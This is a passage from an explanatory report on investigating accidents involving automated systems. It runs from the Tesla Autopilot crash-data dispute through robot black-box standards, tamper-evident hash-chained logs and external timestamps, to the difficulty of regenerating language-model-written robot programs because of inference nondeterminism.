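In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered both computers from the Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years extracting data from wrecked Teslas. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. The hacker objected, and the two sides eventually agreed that he could work from an exact forensic copy of the unit's storage. That October he found the key data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla's servers had received the snapshot. He did not testify at the trial, but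 Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, testified for the plaintiffs about the risk of powering up the unit.

Tesla then said that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. A Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database on purpose. Thadani and Siddiqui do not reconcile the two accounts.

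### What the snapshot showed and what the jury decided

The hacker used the data to make an annotated video of the crash, which the plaintiffs played to the jury. In one frame the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away, and in a later one a pedestrian at about 116 feet. The video also shows the software's planned path, which ran straight through the Tahoe.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla argued that the same video proved he would have had time to react if he had been watching. The distances don't settle the dispute. McGee was travelling at about 62 mph, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. At that speed the car covers 170 feet in about 1.9 seconds and 116 feet in about 1.3, so a warning at either point would have left a driver groping for a phone very little time to react.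 An attentive driver could have seen the end of the road earlier, but the snapshot doesn't measure how much earlier.

The snapshot did show that the car had detected the truck and the people, but the car did not stop. The central dispute was whether this was a design fault. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The plaintiffs' experts said that the car should have braked for hazards outside its lane, monitored the driver with a camera and restricted Autopilot to suitable roads. The snapshot was relevant mainly to braking and warning, and could not show whether a driver-facing camera would have kept McGee's eyes on the road.

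In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility. It set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, according to *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co. Tesla owed 33% of the compensation and all of the punitive damages, a total of $242.57 million.

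Tesla and one of the plaintiffs' own experts, Mary Cummings, both thought that Tesla's handling of the missing data had influenced the verdict, apart from what the data showed, though neither was in the jury room. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom had found insufficient evidence that Tesla withheld the snapshot intentionally, but she ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering it. Tesla complained that the jury nevertheless heard extensive testimony about a cover-up, and that the judge let the plaintiffs argue in closing that its handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt". It also quoted Cummings, who had told a reporter that she thought the jury awarded punitive damages because of the cover-up.

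Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla has appealed. On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. A news search found no ruling on the appeal by early December 2026.

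### When an interested party holds the record

Tesla's strongest argument against a cover-up is that the snapshot helped its case, so it had no reason to hide the file. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that too much had gone wrong for this to be accidental. An investigator may never be able to settle a dispute like this. Either way, Angulo and the Benavides family waited five and a half years for a file that Tesla's servers had received within moments of the crash.

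In another Florida death case, a judge did find in October 2025 that Tesla had deliberately disregarded two 2023 court orders to hand over test records (CleanTechnica, 2025). Tesla's earlier deliveries did not contain the reports the court had ordered, and in July 2025 it produced 123,000 pages of test documents.

Records can also clear a manufacturer. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A company has good reason to hand over such a record promptly. If it hands over unfavourable records more slowly, the cases in which outsiders see the data will make its products look safer than they are.

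Access can also depend on the file format. Fortune (2018) reported that Tesla stored crash data in a proprietary format that only the company could read, so even federal investigators needed its help. The hacker in the Benavides case told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and he could not extract the data if the same crash happened today.

After an accident like the one at the packing bench, the robot's manufacturer may hold the positions that the vision system returned, and the model's provider may hold the prompt. Either company could have to pay for the worker's injury. Tamper-evident logs (see the section on data recorders) can reveal a changed entry, but they can't ensure that a company finds a file or hands it over. That depends partly on legal duties (see the section on European law).

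The employer can prepare for this by having the robot save a copy of every perception value to storage the employer controls. If the employer hasn't done so, an investigator should have someone copy the robot's storage before anyone switches the robot back on, and should write to each company for its records, giving the robot's serial number and the exact time of the incident. If the robot uploads its logs, the investigator should also look for the server's confirmation, which in Miami proved that a second copy had existed.

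## Data recorders built for robots

The perception records from Tempe and Key Largo existed because Uber and Tesla had chosen to collect them. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, want robots to carry a recorder designed for investigators. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), they proposed that every robot continuously record its sensor readings and internal status. They called the device an ethical black box because they thought it would be unethical to leave it out.

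### The argument from aviation

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris et al., 2022) traces the idea of a robot data recorder to the flight recorders that larger aircraft began to carry in 1958. Modern flight recorders store more than 1,000 measurements. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle et al., 2020) argues that robots in homes and hospitals will have more accidents than industrial robots in safety cages, and that these accidents deserve investigations as rigorous as aviation's. It gives the hypothetical example of an elderly woman whose care robot fails to call for help after she falls. Without a recorder, her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why the robot failed.

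The comparison with aviation is weaker when it comes to blame. Air accident investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. They keep this work separate from lawsuits and discipline so that pilots and engineers will talk to them openly. Winfield and Jirotka want the robot's black box to help establish responsibility as well as the cause, but a manufacturer that expects its logs to be used in court has a reason to record less.

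Aircraft software also changes less often, and through controlled updates, so a flight recorder doesn't need to store a copy. A robot that runs generated programs may get new code several times an hour, so its recorder has to save that code as well.

### The fields in the draft standard

Winfield began coding a black box in 2021 for the e-puck, a small wheeled robot. Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) lists what it would log: the robot's type, version and serial number, two motors, eight infrared sensors, the battery level and a decision code. A decision might read `[2, 40, "avoid obstacle right"]`, meaning the robot turned left 40 degrees to avoid something on its right. Data would flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder could not affect the robot's behavior.

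The team built another recorder for a robot called MIRO, then published a draft standard in May 2022. The draft describes one record about the robot, one about the contents of the log, and a long series about what the robot did. The records in that series can include motor commands and actual motor positions, sound, camera images, text commands, the robot's replies, and its decisions with the reasons for them.

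Almost all of these fields are optional. The operational records require only the times, the record's size and a checksum, so a recorder could fill every required field without logging anything about the robot's movements. The robot's version and serial number are optional too. Winfield presented the draft as a first version for comment and acknowledged in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) that it was incomplete.

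Each record must include the time on the recorder's clock and the time on the robot's, so an investigator can calculate the difference. This would have helped with the packing bench case, the constructed accident in which a robot arm broke a worker's finger. The draft's own example shows why times need checking. A "Run" command has a time about 11 seconds earlier than the record before it, and the same time as an earlier "Halt" command. This is presumably a copying error, but an investigator would have to explain it in a real log.

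The suggested recording rates are too slow for a robot arm. By default, the recorder would save motor positions every two seconds and a camera image every ten. At the programmed speed, the final descent at the packing bench took about 0.23 seconds, so a recorder sampling every two seconds would have about a one-in-nine chance of recording any of it. The draft allows faster rates, and two seconds may be enough for a slow robot on wheels.

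The recorder overwrites its oldest record when its storage is full. A recorder with room for 400 records, writing one every two seconds, would start losing data after about 13 minutes. If the robot keeps moving while people attend to the injured person, the recorder may overwrite its records of the accident.

### What investigators established in staged accidents

Winfield and colleagues first worked through an imagined accident. Rose, the woman with the care robot, falls from a chair while reaching for a kitchen cupboard. The recorder shows that the robot had been losing its connection to the home's central hub for 24 hours, that its navigation sensors were producing errors, and that it had played a spoken request for help with the connection. It contains no record of the fall. The cleaner tells the investigators that she regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which had probably damaged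 its sensors. The investigators conclude that the robot didn't cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. Because Winfield and colleagues wrote both the evidence and the conclusion, the case illustrates their method but doesn't test it.

The RoboTIPS project, led by Jirotka, then staged accidents with volunteers. During the pandemic, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues tried an online version in which people played witnesses who find Rose on the floor with bruises on her legs. Their paper, *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (2021), describes the recorder's data as another form of witness testimony.

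In April 2022, the team met in Bristol to act out the accident with a Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels. Winfield (2022) describes the set-up in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*. Five colleagues played the injured man (now Ross instead of Rose), a neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the manager of the housing complex. Only the man playing Ross knew the whole scenario. Two investigators, who knew nothing about it, inspected the scene and the robot, read the log, and questioned witnesses whose testimony was "not always reliable". The investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. RoboTIPS (2025) reports the same result from a full event in July 2022, with five volunteers and two expert investigators.

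These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Winfield withheld the detailed findings of the first run to avoid spoiling the second, and RoboTIPS's summary of the second doesn't separate the log's contribution from that of the witnesses. No team investigated the same accident without a log, so the results have no baseline. Pepper was also following a predefined behavior, which is easier to interpret than a program nobody has seen before.

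In June 2023, the team staged only the investigation for the second scenario, because it didn't want to simulate psychological harm to a child. In the scenario, a girl had become attached to a robot dog, and a software virus changed the dog's behavior. RoboTIPS reports that the investigators found the cause from the testimony and the log.

### The exoskeleton accident

The third scenario has the fullest published account. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident with a motorized suit that helps its wearer lift things. Paul, a warehouse worker wearing the suit, argues with his supervisor, Mike. They scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the suit's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul then goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice, and a box falls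 on his face and knocks him out.

The recorder saved 12 values a second. Six came from sensors that detect muscle activity and from the decisions based on them, and six gave the position, torque and temperature of the elbow joints. Because of a fault, the recorder captured no muscle-sensor data on the day.

The investigators never found out whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the suit's arms during the scuffle, which counted in Paul's favour, but they had little confidence in this evidence without the muscle data. The sampling rate may also have been too low to capture a shove, which can last less than a second.

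The investigators were much more confident about the second accident. Paul, the injured worker, said that the suit had stopped responding and that he couldn't raise his hands to protect his face. His manager thought that Paul had been upset and made a wrong movement. Every value in the log dropped to zero at the time of the fall, so the investigators concluded that the suit had lost power. The log let them settle the dispute in Paul's favor, and they were right, because the script included cutting the power.

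Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power failure, but they also report a suggestion from the debriefing that the zeros could mean the recorder had failed. A regular "heartbeat" entry, showing that the robot was powered up and working, would distinguish the two.

The investigators found the muscle-sensor and control data hard to understand and wanted software that could plot or replay the log. They also thought they should have read the log before interviewing the witnesses, to ask better questions, but warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading because they record only part of what happened. A generated program probably increases that danger, because twelve lines of readable Python with helpful comments look much more like an explanation than a table of elbow torques does.

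Carl Macrae, who led the investigation, had co-written the project's 2020 paper on accident investigation. He didn't know the scenario in advance, but using an investigator with no connection to the project would have been a harder test.

### What IEEE 7001 requires for investigators

The engineering association IEEE has a more general standard for measuring how transparent an autonomous system is to different groups of people. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which has five levels of transparency for accident investigators, each including the ones below it.

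| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide |
|---|---|
| 1 | A device that can record and play back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs, with dates and times |
| 3 | A log in an existing open or industry format that also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualize the log |

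IEEE published the final standard, IEEE 7001-2021, in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). It keeps the five levels for each group, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

Under the draft, a robot with a good user manual and no recorder could comply, because a system only has to reach level 1 for any one group. In one example from Winfield and colleagues, a fictional company chooses level 3 for a hospital cleaning robot and considers levels 4 and 5 unnecessary because the robot has few behaviors and doesn't learn. A robot that runs generated programs isn't limited to a few behaviors, so by the same reasoning it would need a higher level.

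A manufacturer could also easily misapply Level 4 to such a robot by saving each program with the model's comments and presenting them as the reasons for the robot's decisions, even if no sensor reading supported them. The logged reason should include the value the program tested and the result of the test.

### What the draft fields omit for generated programs

The draft black box standard came out a few months before Code as Policies. The table compares the records an investigator would want from the kind of robot Code as Policies describes with the closest fields in the draft.

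| Record needed | Nearest field | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The person's instruction | `txtC` (text command) and `micI` (sound) | Nothing, if the manufacturer uses both optional fields |
| The full prompt | None | The standing text, list of functions and worked examples |
| The generated program | `decC` (decision code and reason) | The code, and when it started running |
| The model's version and settings | None | Everything |
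| The primitives | `botV` (robot version) | The source code of each function as loaded |
| Perception return values | `camF` (camera image) | What the program asked for and what the vision system returned |
| Commands before and after safety limits | `actD` (position demanded of a motor) | The original command and the limit that changed it |
| The robot's movement | `actV` (actual motor position) | Nothing, at a fast enough recording rate |

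The decision code is poorly suited to generated programs because it relies on the manufacturer numbering a robot's decisions in advance, as Winfield did for the e-puck. The program at the packing bench combined a speed, two positions and five arm movements, and nobody had assigned a number to that combination.

Manufacturers could put the missing items into `sysX`, a set of up to 99 fields they can define themselves. But one company might store the prompt in field 4 and another in field 31, so an investigator would need a separate list of field definitions for each, which defeats much of the purpose of a standard. The draft also defines its text fields as ASCII, which has no Chinese characters or accented letters, so a prompt in Mandarin would need further encoding.

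These omissions have little to do with storage. A prompt of 20,000 characters takes up about 20 kilobytes and a short program about one, far less than video.

### The cost of recording what a robot sees

An uncompressed colour image of 1280 by 720 pixels takes up about 2.8 megabytes, at three bytes per pixel. A camera recording thirty images a second produces about 83 megabytes a second, or 300 gigabytes an hour. A robot with one such camera would fill a two-terabyte drive in under seven hours.

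Several methods can reduce this. The figures below are for an eight-hour shift and assume compressed video at 4 megabits a second (a plausible rate for this resolution), ten return values a second at 100 bytes each, and 1,000 saved camera images.

| Method | Storage per shift | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed video | 2.4 terabytes | Cost |
| Compressed video | 14 gigabytes | Loses fine detail |
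| Return values only | 29 megabytes | Can't show why a value was wrong |
| Uncompressed video from 30 seconds before an event to 10 seconds after | 3.3 gigabytes per event | Needs something to trigger it |
| The exact image behind each of 1,000 perception calls | 2.8 gigabytes | Shows nothing between calls |

Compressed video is good enough to show when a hand reached the mat. It is less reliable for retesting the vision system, because compression changes the pixels. If the system misclassified a dark sleeve as the mat by a small margin, it might classify the sleeve correctly in the compressed image.

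Return values take up almost no storage and are enough for replay, but an engineer investigating why the mat's position was wrong would need the image. The values also omit any object the program never queried, such as hands at the packing bench.

Saving only a short window of data works well for crashes. Winfield and colleagues note that a car's recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds, compared with 17 to 25 hours for a flight recorder. But something has to trigger the save, such as an emergency stop or a sudden force on the arm, and a robot that injures someone without setting off the trigger leaves no video. A 30-second recording would also have missed most of the evidence in Rose's case, where the connection had been failing for a day.

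Generated programs often get information about a scene through separate calls, such as `get_obj_pos("handover mat")`, so the robot can save the exact uncompressed image behind each call without using much storage. The packing bench program made two such calls, and their images would take up less than six megabytes. With compressed video and every return value included, a shift with 1,000 calls would need about 17 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte drive would hold nearly 60 such shifts. How long an owner must keep the recordings depends partly on the law (see the section on European law).

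This method doesn't suit a program that checks a position 30 times a second. The method would save every image the camera produced, which would again take up 300 gigabytes an hour.

### What a ROS 2 recording contains

Many robots already have a recording tool. ROS 2 is a widely used software framework in which separate programs exchange messages on named channels called topics. Its recording tool, rosbag, saves the messages on selected topics to a file called a bag. A bag can hold camera images, joint readings and movement commands, each with a timestamp.

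A bag contains only messages sent on recorded topics, so it leaves out values that stay inside a single program. It includes the mat's position only if the vision software sent it on one of those topics, and the same applies to the prompt and the generated program. An engineer could easily fix this by publishing each program's text on its own topic just before the program runs, which would put the code and the joint readings on the same timeline.

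In *The accountability gap in ROS2*, a 2026 discussion on the framework's developer forum, one developer argues that a bag shows what a robot did but that people have to work out why by hand afterwards. This is a particular problem with safety software, which may slow or stop a robot without leaving a signed record of what the planning software requested and what the robot was allowed to do instead.

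Another developer had built a tool for this, originally called `ros2_kinematic_guard`. It sits between the planning software and the robot's wheels, and slows or stops the robot when its movement no longer matches its commands. Each time, it records the planner's command, the command it sent to the wheels instead, and the cause. In the published example, the planner requested 0.8 metres per second and the tool sent 0 because the wheels were slipping.

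At the packing bench, a record like this would show whether a safety filter had pushed the arm off its commanded path.

Every command passes through Sentinel Ledger, which comes from a third developer. Before passing a command on, it saves the requested version, the applied version, the rule that caused any difference between them, and a hash identifying the software and rules then running. A gate next to the motors rejects any command that doesn't arrive inside a valid record.

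This design conflicts with Winfield's principle that a recorder must never affect the robot. A passive recorder can fail without anyone noticing, as the exoskeleton's did, leaving the robot to run unrecorded. Putting the recorder in the command path makes unrecorded movement much harder, but a recorder failure could then stop the robot, possibly while the arm is holding something above a person. The gate's developer says that the gate can't detect whether a record reached the disk, and that one unrecorded command can get through before the gap shows. Another participant points out that software sending commands straight to the wheels would bypass the gate unless the gate is built into the driver or hardware interface.

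One experienced participant in the discussion disagreed that ordinary logs were inadequate. He said that tools for tracing a robot's behavior to its written requirements already exist, and that using a log file with a spreadsheet is not wrong, though it scales badly. He agreed that robotics needs better tools for getting from what happened to why it happened, and argued that slow investigations are workable in aerospace because its accidents are rare. The first developer replied that a signed log, unlike an ordinary one, does not require investigators to trust whoever operates the robot. That matters most when the operator or manufacturer could be liable, as Tesla was in Florida.

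These tools are at an early stage. Sentinel Ledger has run only on a simulated conveyor and doesn't yet work with ROS 2. Quaill, a separate program that checks finished recordings for edits, gaps and changes of control between human and machine, first ran on synthetic logs. Its developer then tested it with real ROS 2 recording software and a fake robot that a scripted operator took over twice. All 1,694 links in Quaill's chain of records matched messages in the recording. This is good evidence that the recording software stored the messages intact, but it doesn't show how well Quaill works when a real robot loses power halfway through a task.

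### How a hash chain reveals changes

The checksum in the draft black box standard can detect accidental damage, but it isn't designed to stop deliberate changes. Somebody who edited a record could calculate a new checksum. A hash chain makes this harder by linking each entry to the one before.

A hash function turns any text into a short code. With SHA-256, a common one, the code is 64 characters long. The same text always gives the same code, the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. A log from the packing bench could use it like this:

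1. The robot writes entry 0, which contains the generated program. It calculates the entry's hash, which we can call A, and stores A with the entry.
2. It writes entry 1, which contains the returned position of the mat and a copy of A. It hashes all of this together to get B.
3. It writes entry 2, which contains the next movement command and a copy of B, and hashes this to get C.

If someone later changes the mat's position in entry 1, the entry's contents no longer produce B, and anyone who recalculates the hash will notice. If the person also replaces B with the correct new hash, entry 2 still contains the old one. To hide the change, the person has to recalculate every later entry.

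*Traceable World State* (2026) describes a log of this kind for robots. The hash of entry *i* is

`h_i = SHA256(C(v_i, i, h_{i-1}, u_i))`

where `v_i` is the version of the record format, `i` is the entry's number, `h_{i-1}` is the previous hash and `u_i` is the new information. `C` puts these into a standard form, with the labels in alphabetical order and no unnecessary spaces, so that two computers hashing the same information get the same result. A program reading the log checks every entry before it returns any of them, and reports the line number of the first one that fails. The writing program also checks the whole existing chain before it adds an entry. That is thorough, but it could become slow. Ten entries a second would make 288,000 in an eight-hour shift.

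### Signatures and outside timestamps

A hash chain on its own doesn't protect a log from someone who controls the whole file. SHA-256 is public, so that person can change one entry and recalculate all the later hashes in moments. Cutting off the end is even easier. The remaining entries still form a valid chain, so a manufacturer could remove the last ten seconds before an injury without the chain's check detecting it.

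*AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes a security system for robots controlled by language models, deals with this by periodically signing the latest hash or sending it to a separate trusted service. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The key holder can still rewrite the log and sign it again, so a signature gives an injured worker little protection against a manufacturer that holds the key.

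An outside timestamp is stronger. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard, the robot sends its latest hash to a timestamping service, which returns a signed statement of the hash and the time. The service receives only the hash, so it gets no information about the people the robot has filmed. If someone later rewrites the log, its hashes will no longer match the signed statement.

That only works if the receipt survives. One participant in the ROS 2 discussion described how a key holder could rewrite the chain, throw away the old receipts and get new ones. Sentinel Ledger therefore also checks the delay between the entries and each receipt. A log of Tuesday's accident with a receipt from Friday should make an investigator suspicious. An employer could also have receipts sent automatically to storage that the manufacturer can't reach.

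The interval between receipts matters too. If the robot gets one every hour, someone could rewrite the entries from up to an hour before an accident without contradicting any receipt. *AuthGuard-R* suggests that a high-risk system might secure the latest hash after every privileged action. Blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain together, can serve the same purpose but may be slower. In *RODEO* (2026), a laboratory robot that collected rubbish submitted proof of each finished job to a blockchain, and validation took about a minute, which is fast enough to confirm a finished job but far too slow to approve each movement of an arm.

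None of these methods can show that an entry was true when the robot wrote it. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) similarly points out that the security features of ROS 2 protect messages from tampering in transit but don't establish that the data match the robot's physical state. If the vision system mistook the worker's sleeve for the mat, the log would contain the wrong position for the mat, even if the entry was correctly hashed, signed and timestamped.

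## Asking the model to write the same program again

A signed and timestamped log can show that nobody has changed the program from the packing bench since the robot saved it, but not whether the model would write such a program again. The obvious way to find out is to send the recorded prompt back to the model, which is called regeneration.

Programmers are used to compilers, which turn source code into instructions for a processor and preserve the meaning of the code every time. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an article by the computer security company Trail of Bits, points out that language models offer no such guarantee, and that the same prompt sent twice will probably produce different code. An owner who keeps the prompt but discards the program therefore can't count on getting the program back.

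### One prompt, 1,000 runs

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should give the same text.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test of whether a model gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. The company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

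All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The company then replaced some of the routines that do the model's arithmetic, and all 1,000 answers came out the same.

A twelve-line robot program is much shorter than these answers, so it has fewer places to diverge. Microsoft warns customers that a higher limit on output length generally makes responses less repeatable.

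### How other people's requests change the answer

Computers store a model's scores with a limited number of digits, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, rounding to three significant digits after every step. Working from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. The same thing happens with the next two 4s, so the total is 1,000. Now suppose two processors each add one pair. The first gets 1,000 and the second gets 8. Adding those results gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

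*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a server would switch between these two methods. Servers process requests from many users in batches. If a batch contains only one request, the software may split each sum between processors so that none sits idle. If it contains four, there is enough work to give each processor whole sums, which it adds straight through. Batch size therefore affects the last digits of the scores.

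A tiny difference in token scores usually doesn't change the output. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one scores highest. The chosen token then becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different token can change everything after it. In a robot program, the near-tie might come right after `close_gripper()`, where the next line could either check the grip or move the arm.

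Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor, and every result was identical. It therefore rejects a more familiar explanation, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would also give the same answers. An investigator can't recreate that set, because most of it was whatever other customers were asking when the robot sent its prompt.

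Running a model on the owner's own computer, one request at a time, removes the variation caused by other customers' requests, but other sources remain. The server may still split a long prompt into pieces, or reuse stored calculations from an earlier prompt that began the same way. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested this reuse in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. With vLLM's default settings and a small Llama model, the scores matched exactly in only 3 of 14 comparisons. If a robot puts the same standing text at the start of every prompt, the server would reuse calculations often.

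### The cost of repeatable output

Repeatable arithmetic is slower because the software can't always use the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a small Qwen model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with ordinary routines and 55 seconds with repeatable ones, or 42 after some improvement. Zhao and colleagues found that repeatable arithmetic cut a server's output by up to 74% with larger models. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs repeatable results can slow every other request in its batch, and in one test this cut the server's total output by 56%. A provider has little reason to accept such slowdowns just because an accident inquiry might someday need repeatable results.

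Repeatable output became faster to produce during 2026. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately, then pad every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. This lets the server keep most of its fast routines, and it produced between 15% and 324% more text in the same time than the earlier repeatable method. For all 32 test prompts, each of the three models gave the same output whether the prompt ran alone or in a batch of 32. The test covered at most eight tokens per prompt, about one line of Python, though a mathematical argument extends the guarantee to longer outputs. The guarantee holds only if the hardware, routines and number format stay the same, so an investigator working a year later would need the old software and the same kind of chip.

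Qin and colleagues set a stricter standard, calling a system deterministic if the same model, set-up, prompt and starting state for the random choices always produce scores that are identical to the last bit. They tested the repeatable-output modes of vLLM and a rival program, SGLang. With a small Gemma model, all four configurations they tried produced mismatches in every kind of test. Their own software matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and computer-checked proofs support its design, but it is slower than the ordinary modes. Mismatched scores don't always change the text, but a robot maker who reports that the repeatable mode was on should be able to show that it works with the model they used.

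If such a mode was working on the day of the accident, investigators can check the log by regenerating the program. Getting the same program would be strong evidence that the saved prompt and settings are complete, while getting a different one would mean that something is missing from the log or has changed since.

### How much generated code varies

Early studies mostly measured answers to test questions. According to *PromptResponse* (2026), Atil and colleagues found in 2025 that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs at settings meant to be deterministic.

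For code, the amount of variation depends heavily on the model. Jacopin (2026, *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*) asked models to write a priority queue, a standard data structure, up to 50 times each at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the same file every time, while Mistral Medium produced 50 different files in 50 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 produced six versions in one set of ten runs.

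Programs with different text can behave the same way. All of Opus's versions passed every test and differed only in details such as variable names and comments. Mistral's 50 Python versions passed too. But when Jacopin asked Mistral for the same structure in Rust, a stricter language, only 31 of 50 programs compiled. An investigator should therefore compare what regenerated programs do and not just count the different files.

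Identical programs can also be wrong. Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate a one-line function from C to Python, and all three gave the same answer, which subtly changed the function's meaning because very large numbers behave differently in the two languages.

When a model writes the same robot program again, the new version can differ in ways that change the outcome. Tripathi, Bafghi and Raissi (2026), in *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*, had models write programs to steer a simulated robot around obstacles on a flat map, with five separate runs per model. On the first attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed all the tests in three of its five runs, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each did so in two, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did so in none. Five runs are far too few to measure a success rate, since two successes in five are consistent with a true rate anywhere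 from about 5% to 85%.

*RoboInspector* (Ying, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports 50 trials for each combination of task, instruction and model, including some with the Code as Policies system. In a rubbish-disposal task on another system, VoxPoser, GPT-4o succeeded in 64% of trials when the instruction gave only an object and an action ("throw the rubbish") and in 82% when it also gave the purpose ("drop the rubbish into the bin"). The objects moved between trials, so these rates reflect variation in the scene as well as in the code. Still, the difference suggests that anyone regenerating a program should use the injured person's exact words.

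A particular program is hard to reproduce, but the rate at which a model makes mistakes can be quite stable. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, had three models each write three C++ programs for each of 851 problems, at temperature 1, and ran the programs with tools that detect faults such as writing outside the permitted memory. The share of faulty programs from any one model varied by at most 1.8 percentage points across the three rounds. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of small models repairing their own code, similarly found that fresh programs reproduced the overall effect but not the outcome of each task. An investigator therefore has a reasonable chance of measuring how often a model makes a certain kind of mistake, even with little hope of getting one particular program back.

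### What else can change before the test

The investigator needs the original sampling settings, but some providers no longer let customers choose them. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which resells access to models, says that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature a customer sends. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) compared five models from different companies, and two of the providers didn't accept a temperature for the model tested. In such cases the log can record only that the provider's default applied.

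Setting the temperature to 0 for the test would be a mistake if the robot used a higher one. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compared default settings with temperature 0 in a different field, having models fill in a depression questionnaire as imaginary patients. In some borderline cases, a model scored sometimes above and sometimes below the cut-off at its default setting, but always on the same side at temperature 0. Testing a robot's model at temperature 0 could similarly hide a hazard that appears in a third of the programs it writes at the original setting.

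Some services also accept a seed, a number meant to fix the random choices. OpenAI promises only a "best effort" to repeat the output. It returns a fingerprint that identifies its server configuration, which may change a few times a year. Even with the same seed, request settings and fingerprint, outputs will "mostly" be identical. The fingerprint is still worth logging, because a new one means the configuration has changed. The seed may not be available for long. Users on OpenAI's forum, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, report that the company has marked it as deprecated in its older interface and left it out of Responses, the interface OpenAI recommends for new projects.

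Part of the prompt may be hidden from the robot's owner. If the robot sends "Bring me the white cup, quickly" to the manufacturer's server, the manufacturer may add its own rules, the list of functions and the earlier programs from that session before passing the prompt to the model. An owner who logs only the spoken instruction can't regenerate anything useful. The manufacturer has to supply the rest, and it may have edited the fixed parts of the prompt since the accident.

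The model can change too. *PromptResponse* cites a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues that found the accuracy of the same GPT-4 model changed over time. Jacopin saw clear reversals between named versions. Three successive Claude Opus models left out all 28 tests supplied in the Rust prompt, and the next one, Opus 4.6, kept them all. If an older model similarly left out a grip check and a newer one included it, a test on the newer model would make the accident look like a rare event. Some providers offer dated versions, such as `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05`, and a robot that uses one leaves a much better record than a robot that always uses the latest model.

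A dated version of a model helps only while somebody still runs it. The plan for *Specification Before Generation* included a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the company hosting it withdrew it before the study began. OpenAI replaced another planned model on the day of the tests. Accident cases can last for years, as Benavides v. Tesla did.

The owner can keep a copy of an open-weight model's weights and the software that ran them, but only the provider can do this for a hosted model. A provider may still have the weights after it stops selling access to a model, so an investigator should write early to ask when it will withdraw the model, and whether it will keep a working copy or run the test itself.

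### What the saved program still proves

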